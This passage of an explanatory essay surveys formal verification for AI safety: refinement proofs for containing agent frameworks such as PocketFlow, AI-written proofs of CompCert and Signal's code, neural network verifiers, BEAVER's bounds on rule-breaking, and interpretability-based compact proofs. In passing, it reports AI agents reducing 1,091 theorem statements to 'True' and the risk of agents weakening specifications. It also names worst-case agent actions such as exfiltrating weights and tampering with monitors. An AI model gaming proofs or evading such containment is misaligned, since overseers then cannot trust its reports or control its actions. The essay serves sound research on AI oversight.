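- Suppose it holds and c isn't 0. The program deletes a file and c falls by 1. Since c was at least 1, d was at most 2, so the description allows the deletion too, and d rises by 1. The sum is still 3.
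- Suppose it holds and c = 0. The program refuses. The description has d = 3 and also refuses, so neither number changes.

Every run of the program therefore has a matching run of the description, with the same requests and the same deletions. No run of the description deletes a fourth file, so no run of the program does.

If the programmer writes the test as "c is at least 0" by mistake, it always passes, because c is a byte that can't be negative. When c is 0, the program deletes a fourth file and c wraps round to 255. The description has d = 3 at that point and allows only a refusal, so the program's step has no match and the proof can't be finished. A refinement proof that went down to the bytes would also have caught the wrap-round error in the office's budget program.

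Engineers can stack these proofs, from an abstract description to an algorithm, then to source code, then to machine instructions, and each layer only has to match the one above. The stacked proofs establish only that the machine instructions are safe. A useless program that refused every deletion would also refine the description.

### An agent framework verified in Dafny

An agent framework is the program that interprets a model's output as an action and carries it out. Moon and Varshney verified a small one called PocketFlow, and they believe this was the first deductive verification of any agent framework. They used Dafny, a programming language in which people write conditions next to the code and an automatic solver tries to prove the code meets them.

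Their Dafny program represents the AI as a procedure with no body. The procedure's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type `Action`, so Dafny has to prove the conditions for every value of that type. Verification engineers call this "havoc". It serves the same purpose as the unrestricted symbol for the agent's proposals in the budget proof.

Their theorem is about two systems, an abstract description M and a program I. At each step, a system in state s receives an action a from the AI, emits an event e and moves to a state s′. The event is either an effect on the outside world or a record that nothing happened. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is acceptable, and each system has its own, Πₘ and Πᵢ. The program I refines M if somebody can supply a relation between their states and another between their events, such that:

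1. The two starting states are related.
2. Whenever their states are related and I takes a step on an action a, M can take a step on the same a that emits a related event and ends in a related state.
3. For every pair of steps matched in this way, if M's step satisfies Πₘ, then I's step satisfies Πᵢ.

The theorem applies when I refines M and every run of M satisfies Πₘ at every step, whatever actions arrive. Every run of I then satisfies Πᵢ at every step, however the AI chooses its actions.

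The proof follows the shared-drive example. For any run of the program, conditions 1 and 2 let you build, one step at a time, a run of M with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Πₘ by assumption, and by condition 3, the result carries over to the program. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, including those an AI plans using everything it has seen so far.

For PocketFlow, the `Action` type has four variants, and the policy has three rules. The framework may read only files inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. If the model requests anything else, the framework emits no effect.

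Moon and Varshney used AI to write most of the formal material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reasoning. They hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety properties, so that it couldn't simply describe what the code already did. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework. In one run where the code wasn't hidden, a condition came out true only because it referred to a field that was always empty. Hiding the code still doesn't guarantee that the properties are the right ones.

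### What the guarantee rests on

To apply the theorem to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the framework's typed actions and the formal system has an event to represent it. This combines the isolation and coverage assumptions from the office example, and Dafny can't check it.

The rest of the trusted base consists of the policy, the two relations, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and some unverified code that turns the model's raw text into a value of type `Action`. The trusted base does not include the model, its prompts or its training.

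Dafny's compiler also generates the Python that runs. To get the guarantee, users must therefore run the generated Python instead of PocketFlow's original code, and trust the compiler's translation. Moon and Varshney tested the result with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They note that their formal system leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware behaviour.

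They argue that these assumptions are better than the ones behind alignment training, because a smarter model doesn't make a fixed piece of code any less correct. This is true of the code, but less clearly true of effect exclusivity, which includes the assumption of isolation.

Some properties can't be written into a policy. A policy can refer only to an action, its arguments, the event and the system's state, so it can require that an email goes only to approved addresses, but not that the email is true. Moon and Varshney therefore put honesty, non-deception and non-manipulation outside their method, and leave them to methods that work on the model's output. This excludes most of what people worry about with a chatbot whose only action is to show text to a user.

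A policy of this form also applies to only one step at a time. The state can include a history, so the policy can enforce a rule like "no more than three deletions", but it can't express strict definitions of secrecy, which compare what an observer would see in two different runs.

Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by how many situations each one covers. Red teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults) covers the inputs somebody tried, alignment training covers at best a stated distribution of inputs, and containment verification covers every situation. The ranking makes containment verification look a little better than it is, because it compares complete coverage of a narrow property with partial coverage of much broader ones. For example, a universal guarantee about file paths does not help make an assistant honest.

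Still, a policy can describe many of the worst actions an agent could take. Moon and Varshney list sending model weights to an unapproved destination, making irreversible payments, wiping files and tampering with monitoring systems. How much a proof helps with these depends on how narrow the interface is. If an agent is permitted to "run any shell command", the policy can restrict almost nothing about what the command does. PocketFlow's interface has four variants, which is about as narrow as a framework gets, and Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be interfaces with dozens of variants.

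### The cost of a proof

For decades, the practical objection to verifying software was the amount of labor it took. seL4 is a small operating system core whose proof shows that its C code refines an abstract specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the work at twenty years. That almost certainly means twenty person-years, since the seL4 team published the proof in 2009 after a few years of work.

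CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, is the other famous case. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, so a proof about source code is worth less without some assurance about compilation. CompCert's theorem is that whenever it compiles a C program successfully, the resulting assembly code's observable behavior is one the C program allowed, provided the C program never does anything the language leaves undefined. The proof treats each stage of compilation as a separate refinement and chains them together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that the developers wrote 42,000 lines of Rocq for the first verified version, roughly three person-years of work spread over five years.

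AI models have since become good at this work. In September 2025, the vericoding benchmark tested whether models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, but part of the gap probably comes from the tools, because Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for many small steps, while Lean needs a complete proof.

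The gap for Lean didn't last. Yao's 95.0% in 2026 was on similar Lean tasks. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code on CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, and found that it could certify programs against correct specifications for 87.5% of the problems. Logical Intelligence, which sells a Lean prover called Aleph, reports 100% on a third benchmark, Verina, in *Aleph prover*. On 100 tasks from real software, it reports 94% for Aleph, 69% for Aristotle (a rival from Harmonic) and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. Logical Intelligence chose that comparison to include its own product, but its figures, like the others, suggest that short, self-contained tasks are no longer a very informative test of the best systems.

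Large programs are a better test, because a change to one definition can break thousands of proofs elsewhere. Wang and colleagues moved the core of the current CompCert from Rocq to Lean, which meant reconstructing about 149,000 lines. One expert directing a team of AI agents finished in roughly six weeks and met all 4,908 recorded proof obligations. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, and most of the rest dealt with organising the work.

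CompCert's original developers had to discover which definitions and relations would make the proof work. The agents had a great advantage because the Rocq version already contained them. The translation still needed close attention. The first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to the trivial statement "True".

The port also gives some evidence about the work that follows a finished proof, which used to be a large part of the total effort. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean version of CompCert produce faster programs while keeping its correctness theorem. Measured by running time, the resulting programs were 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert, and an equal effort on the Rocq version gained 2.3%. This was one attempt in each language, and part of the difference existed before the agent started, so it is weak evidence for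 comparing Lean with Rocq. But in both cases an AI changed a verified compiler and repaired its proof within a day.

### Verification in industry

Companies have concentrated on cryptographic code, which is short, has published standards that serve as specifications, and does great damage when wrong. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a mistaken change to one Linux distribution's copy of OpenSSL made the secret keys it generated guessable.

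That paper describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses. The verification took 11.4 hours, cost $466.99 in model fees, and left the library's executable code unchanged. CryptoProver started from statements of what the library's public functions should do and a trusted collection of mathematical facts, and it wrote the internal specifications and proofs itself. The price doesn't include preparing those starting materials. CryptoProver also verified the portable version of an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, but not the versions that use special processor instructions.

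Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where people and AI agents prove that it matches the published standard. The engineers write normal Rust and don't have to limit themselves to a special subset for the proof. Son Ho, one of the researchers, says in slides from Lean (2026) that they are verifying code faster than they can write it. Microsoft has released verified code for SHA-3, a standard hash function, and for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers.

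The verification firm Runtime Verification has built a similar pipeline from other companies' tools. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how existing tools translate production Rust into Lean, shared libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and Aristotle and Aleph search for proofs. Amazon also uses verified code in AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse pooled data. The service adds random noise to protect individuals, and the slides from Lean describe a verified program that generates the noise more than twice as fast as a common unverified one.

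Proofs that are easier to produce can also shrink the trusted base. Dafny and Verus both rely on a large automatic solver called Z3, and a fault in Z3 could make them accept a false claim. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check a solver's answers, and used them to remove Z3 from the trusted base of Verus for the Rust packages in the study. Nobody reviewed the agents' code by hand. The researchers instead protected the specifications so that the agents couldn't make the task easier by changing what they had to prove.

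### Signal's cryptographic code

The largest of these projects so far is Google DeepMind's. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified the main protections in Signal's messaging protocol, down to machine instructions. WhatsApp and Google Messages also base their encryption on this protocol.

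The team worked on a compiled program for AArch64, the processor family in most phones. Checking the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, so there was no need for something like CompCert. It also makes the proof much longer, because somebody has to define what the processor does. Tom's Hardware describes the main stages:

1. People fixed the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications or finding proofs.
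2. Agents defined the processor's instructions, registers and memory in Lean, along with the behaviour of a Linux process.
3. People and agents wrote formal versions of Signal's security goals.
4. Agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the security of the protocol.
5. They produced another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled instructions behave as the specifications require.

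Lean's kernel checked about 6.5 million lines, though the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement says only "over three million". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that people have to trust about 26,000 further lines. These contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. The kernel therefore checked about 250 lines for each line that people have to trust.

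The security theorems are more demanding than a rule about file paths. One group concerns attackers with ordinary computers and covers the whole exchange, from setting up a conversation to sending messages. It includes proofs that messages stay confidential and authentic, that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages, and that the conversation becomes secure again after an intrusion ends. These proofs rely on stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. A separate proof shows that the initial handshake stays secret even from a future attacker with a quantum computer, but it uses a simplified model in which no one can learn anything from encrypted data without the right key.

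People worked mainly on deciding what to prove. DeepMind's researchers write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that experts reviewed every specification and that agents picked out about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. The project took four weeks, and Google hasn't disclosed what it cost. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) says the project had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes one such set of proofs, which run automatically and raise an error whenever an engineer's change breaks them.

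The team found no new vulnerabilities. To check that their theorems could fail, they put two previously fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This rules out theorems so weak that any program would satisfy them, but two bugs are too few to show how many other faults the specifications would miss.

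Much of Signal remains unverified. The compiled program was a small command-line tool linked to libsignal, Signal's reference library, and the proofs cover two-person conversations but not all of the library. They exclude key generation and the phone app itself, so code elsewhere in the app that copied messages after decryption wouldn't contradict any of the theorems. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proofs represent low-level cryptographic components by contracts, which are statements of what each component should do, without verifying the components themselves. CryptoProver's result about curve25519-dalek covers one such component, but it concerns Rust source code and uses Verus, so it can't be used directly in a Lean proof about machine code.

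The Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the organisation behind Lean started Signal Shot in April 2026, a public project that aims to verify both the protocol and the complete app. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that "there is a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

The Signal result matters for AI safety mainly because developers can no longer assume that verifying the important programs around a model would take a decade. But Signal's code isn't an agent framework, and cryptographers had spent years defining what "secure" should mean for it before agents wrote any Lean. Nobody has done comparable work for AI agents, which is why PocketFlow's policy has only three rules.

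### What security specialists expect

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda based on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about which work would do most to make AI systems secure. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, permission frameworks for AI agents third, and hardware protection for the parts of a running AI system fourth.

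The agenda's goal for verification is to provide mechanisms that provably prevent particular dangerous or unaligned actions, such as unauthorised exfiltration. This is close to what Moon and Varshney offer, and it includes no proof that a model is aligned or that its effects on the world are safe. One of the agenda's authors co-founded Watertight AI, which sells oversight tools for agents, and the agenda discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market. RAND, where several of the authors work, had independent reviewers look for signs that this interest had influenced the agenda. The ranking itself came from the people consulted, who ranked eight other things above formal verification.

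## The view that the network itself can be proved safe

Moon and Varshney leave honesty out of their method because a policy about actions can't be used to judge what a text means. A proof that covers what a model writes has to be about the network itself. Such a proof is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and each step of its calculation is simple arithmetic.

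Neural network verification means proving that a given network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set. For a network that reads road signs, the set might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%, and the limit might be that "stop" keeps the highest score. The proof would cover all of these versions but wouldn't extend to a different photograph.

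### Two ReLUs and one input

Most networks alternate between taking weighted sums of their inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes

y = relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x)

The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, finds an upper limit on y by tracking only the range of each quantity. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU gives at most 0.5, and y is at most 1.

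This is true but too high. The first ReLU reaches 0.5 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = 0, and interval bounds lose track of the fact that both use the same x. Splitting into two cases brings it back:

- If x ≥ 0.5, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≤ 0.5, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5.

The true maximum is therefore 0.5. If safety requires y ≤ 0.6, interval bounds fail to prove it and the two cases succeed.

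Splitting always works, because once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the whole network becomes one linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. But with n separate inputs, each feeding its own copy of this unit, each unit can be in either case independently of the others, so there are 2ⁿ combinations.

A verifier could treat each unit separately if the network only added them up, but later layers can combine them in other ways. A unit reaches 0.5 only when its input is exactly 0 or 1, so the sum of n units reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. Further layers could then lower the output for every string of 0s and 1s that fails to solve some logic puzzle. Proving that the output stays below n/2 would amount to proving that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential work on all such puzzles. A verifier can always settle the question for a network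 of this kind, unlike some questions about programs in general, but doing so may take too long.

### From Reluplex to branch and bound

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which made exact verification practical for small networks. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and first solves only the linear constraints, using the standard simplex method. It then repairs the input-output pairs that break the ReLU rule, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. They applied Reluplex to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs, where checking every combination of ReLU cases would have meant about 10⁹⁰ checks.

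Later methods do more computation to get tighter bounds, so they need to check fewer cases. They bound each quantity above and below with straight lines instead of a fixed range. When z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, relu(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25. In the example, this means the first ReLU is at most 0.5x and the second is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 0.5, which is the exact answer, without any splitting.

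Lines don't always give a tight enough bound. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and consider relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂). Interval bounds show that this is at most 4, and lines show that it is at most 3, but the true maximum is 2. A verifier can therefore prove a limit of 3.5 with lines alone, but to prove a limit of 2.5 it has to split the inputs into cases. Branch and bound automates this by computing a bound for each case, dropping the case if the bound proves the limit, and splitting it in two otherwise. The amount of work therefore depends on how far the network's true maximum is below the limit, as well as on the network's size.

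The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It uses gradient ascent, a method of repeated small improvements, to choose better slopes for the lines. It also uses the information from each split when computing the bounds, and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. In July 2026 it won the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

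### What the 2026 competition covered

The organisers set 3,618 problems about 553 networks, in 30 groups called benchmarks. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of the benchmarks:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
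|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying large images | 138 million | 150,000 |

Many of the properties, like the road-sign one, require that small changes to an input not change the answer. Others concern power systems, malware detection or the stability of a controller. A new specification format can also express properties that relate several networks to each other.

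These are the sizes of the benchmark problems, and tools can run out of time before solving them. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 1,270 times as many. Language models like GPT-3 are transformers, and GPT-3 is more than two million times larger than the transformers in the image classification benchmark above.

Language models differ from the competition's networks in what has to be proved, as well as in size. Every problem in the competition comes with a precise limit on some numbers. For a language model, people would want to rule out things like helping someone make a poison, and nobody can write that as an inequality about the network's outputs.

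The verdicts also fall short of machine-checked proofs. A tool that correctly reports a property as proved scores 10 points, and one that gives a wrong answer loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. A false "proved" can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its search finds no violation, and its developer calls these verdicts unsound. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones.

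So the whole verifier is part of the trusted base, unless it also produces a proof that a small kernel can check. This matters in practice because the developers of the second-place tool, vibecheck, created it in two months with Claude Code.

### Bounding how often a language model breaks a rule

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities it computes. The same prompt can produce a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one on the next try. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) therefore ask in *BEAVER* how probable it is that the reply to a given prompt obeys a given rule.

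The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that a reply obeys the rule is the sum of these products over every reply that obeys it. There are far too many replies to list, so BEAVER explores the most probable ones first and updates a lower and an upper bound on the sum as it goes. The lower bound is the total probability of the replies it has found to obey the rule, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the replies it has found to break it.

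Suppose the rule forbids printing an email address from a certain list:

| Step | What BEAVER learns | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | The reply starts with "Sorry" (0.7), "Sure" (0.2) or something else (0.1) | 0 | 1 |
| Continue from "Sorry" | The reply ends there with probability 0.9, so 0.63 obeys the rule | 0.63 | 1 |
| Continue from "Sure" | A listed address follows with probability 0.6, so 0.12 breaks the rule | 0.63 | 0.88 |

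Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the reply obeys the rule less than 90% of the time. In this example, three runs of the model are enough to decide whether the prompt is risky, although a quarter of the probability is still unexplored. They prove that always extending the most probable unfinished reply resolves everything above a chosen probability in the fewest runs.

The tests of BEAVER covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all far larger than any network in the competition. Each task used 300 prompts, which wrapped ordinary test requests in system prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, leaving 20 undecided. A method that draws replies at random and adds up their probabilities certified only 34 as risky, even with over four times as many runs.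 BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

Wadhwa and colleagues also looked at models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took cases where the reasoning contained a draft of secure code. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, BEAVER certified that the final answer would be insecure more than 10% of the time, which someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

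BEAVER can handle large models because it uses only the network's output probabilities, not its weights, but this also limits what it can prove. Each bound holds for one prompt, so a claim about many prompts is a statistical estimate from a sample. Replies in the tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and longer replies take more computation. A model can be rated "safe" and still break the rule one time in ten. The rule must also be one that a program can check, and for toxicity that program was another neural network, so the theorem is about what that network classifies as toxic.

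BEAVER's best results so far are proofs that models are unsafe. These are useful before a release, but a safety case needs proof that a model is safe. Moon and Varshney list BEAVER with two statistical methods, C³LLM and Lumos, and argue that no method acting on the model can give a guarantee for every situation. Small networks are an exception, since a robustness proof covers every input in its set, but nobody has yet shown that the argument is wrong for language models.

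### Why understanding a network shortens a proof

Proving something about every input without running the network on each one requires looking inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned by studying its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding that algorithm can make a proof shorter.

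They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The theorem to prove has the form "this model's accuracy is at least b", and the proof comes in two parts:

1. A program C reads the weights and returns a number b.
2. A mathematical argument shows that, for any weights at all, the number C returns is never higher than the true accuracy.

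The second part is short and only has to be written once. The record of running C makes up most of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

The simplest C runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. The resulting bound is exact, but each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64.

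To do better, they studied what the models had learned. A transformer contains attention heads, which give each item in the input a weight and pass on the weighted average. In these models, the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The head then copies whatever it gave weight to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

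This lets a proof deal with inputs in groups. Because the head passes on an average, a mixture of numbers can't push the model's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst simpler input made from the same numbers. For the input 10, 30, 50, 20, the proof only has to check inputs whose largest number is 50, whose last number is 20, and which contain at most one other value, either 10 or 30. This cuts the number of combinations from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³, and the proof can assume the worst order for each.

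Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. The table gives the average over all the models for some of them:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid looping over three numbers at once | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate one path through the model | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
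| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation's error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points, but shorter proofs lose much more.

The trick for adding bounds addresses the same weakness as the ReLU example. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only loop over two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately allows y to take one value in f and another in g. If g depends mostly on y, the proof can add the average of g over z to f, so that both use the same y, and bound only the small remainder separately. Someone can know that this will help only if they have noticed that g barely depends on z, which is a fact about what this network learned.

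Understanding also affected how good the bounds were at a fixed proof length. Some of the shorter strategies treat the attention weights as depending only on each number's size. The more closely a model fit this description, the higher the accuracy the same strategy could prove.

Gross and colleagues identified the algorithm by studying one model, and the same programs worked on all 151. This would help developers who retrain a system often, since they would only need to run C again. But the theorem is about average accuracy. A proof that a model behaves well on 95% of inputs doesn't show which inputs make up the other 5%, and an attacker would look for those. A guarantee against attackers needs a bound of 100%, or a separate proof about the dangerous inputs.

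### The errors that grow

A proof must allow for the worst case in whatever it doesn't explain. In these models, one table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and it consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. Multiplying out the matrices shows how small the remainder is. To save computation, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification causes only a small error, but the proof then had to allow for the errors combining in the most harmful way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

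They suspect this will be common, because there may be no short explanation of why the noise in a network does not accumulate. They suggest that heuristic arguments, which describe typical behaviour, might replace worst-case proof.

Later work studied somewhat harder networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation of these networks was more complete than earlier ones and gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method to the ReLU layers that Gross and colleagues had left out. It aimed to check a layer in time proportional to the number of its parameters, which is the minimum because the check has to use each parameter at least once. *Evaluating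 Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, because a proof's length and bound together measure how simple and accurate the explanation is.

In all of this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity at many layers as a combination of a few recurring features. The idea is to follow the features through the model and bound the error at each layer:

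εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, and tₗ is the new error the layer adds, partly because features interact. If every Kₗ is 2 and every tₗ is 0.01, the bound exceeds ten million after 30 layers, though the real error may stay tiny throughout.

The experiments mostly used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 80% but made its reconstructions of the model's activity about 20% worse. With a milder version of that training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of a layer's contribution, up from 10%. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single ReLU layer, but the errors are still too large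 for any useful bound on the whole model. The paper presents the automation as possible only in principle.

Another approach is to cover a small region around one input instead of all inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends explanations found on a single input to a bounded neighbourhood of it. One way it tightens the bounds is by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two weights, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and both multiply the value 10. Interval bounds put the result between 8 and 12, but since the weights add up to 1, it is exactly 10. The method loses the global coverage that made compact proofs attractive.

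### Replacing the network with readable code

If a network has learned a simple algorithm, people could also write the algorithm as ordinary code and verify the code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this automatically. His group trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add binary numbers. A program then analyzed the network and produced Python code for the algorithm it had learned. The group rewrote the code in Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including numbers much longer than those in the training data.

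It's easy to see why the code is simpler to verify. Binary addition goes from right to left and carries a 1 when necessary. At each position, the code adds the two digits a and b to the carry c, writes down a digit o, and passes on a new carry c′, so that a + b + c = o + 2c′. After n positions, let S be the number written so far, and let A and B be the numbers formed by the last n digits of the two inputs. The proof shows that

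S + 2ⁿ · c = A + B

Both sides start at 0. The next position adds 2ⁿ · (a + b) to the right side. On the left, 2ⁿ · o + 2ⁿ⁺¹ · c′ replaces 2ⁿ · c. The new terms equal 2ⁿ · (a + b + c), so the left side also grows by 2ⁿ · (a + b). These few lines prove the equation for numbers of every length. No such short argument is available for the network's weights until somebody recognises the carry in them.

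However, the proof is about the code, not the network. If the network keeps running and the code only explains it, somebody still has to prove that the two always agree, which is neural network verification again. Tegmark avoids this by running the code instead of the network, which works when the code can do everything the network was meant to do. Gross and colleagues mention similar work by Michaud and others, which also concerned very small recurrent networks.

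Developers use large networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Tegmark expects that most of a language model's parameters store facts, and that people will learn to separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms worth proving things about. This would help a great deal if it worked, but Tegmark presents it in the talk as a prediction. The facts can also be dangerous, since even a verified lookup algorithm is unsafe if its database includes a recipe for nerve gas.

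### Whether the size of the theorem matters

People need to read only the parts of a theorem that state what they want, because a machine does the checking. This answers the more basic objection that nobody could read a theorem that has to contain the whole model. Leike estimates that such a theorem about GPT-3 would take up 175 gigabytes.

Compact proofs already have this structure. The general theorem, that C never returns more than the true accuracy, holds for any weights and contains none of them. A person can read it, along with the definition of accuracy and the description of the network's design. The weights are used only when C runs. Nobody has to read them, as long as they are the weights of the model in use, which is easy to check by comparing two files.

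A machine could also process 175 gigabytes. A check that used each parameter once would take about as much arithmetic as generating one token. A kernel is much slower than ordinary software, but even at a millionth of a second per parameter it would finish the check in about two days. If that were too slow, people could let ordinary software run C and accept a larger trusted base. They could also train a smaller model with similar abilities and prove the theorem about that model instead.

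The serious problem is the size of the proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of a thousand tokens, so no proof can go through them one by one. It has to group them, which requires knowing what the network does with them. Handling a theorem of 175 gigabytes and a proof ten times as long would be a manageable engineering task, but nobody knows whether a proof anywhere near that short exists for a language model. Leike's objection therefore holds against people reading the theorem, but whether it holds for machines depends on how well anyone can understand a large network.

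### How far understanding has come

Until recently, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has turned to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

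Besides difficulty, Lindsey gives urgent demand as a reason for Anthropic's change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less, and recent incidents of misbehaviour needed investigating. A team may put aside a long project for such reasons without thinking it hopeless. Still, nobody has proved a limit on the errors in a text summary of what a model is "thinking", so the work that is going well helps with monitoring but doesn't provide material for a proof.

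Some researchers have become more optimistic. *I Can See Everything*, a post from October 2026, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, that networks are much tidier than most of the field believed. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, often with small related ones. The post calls this an important result but expresses doubt that it means interpretability will soon be solved.

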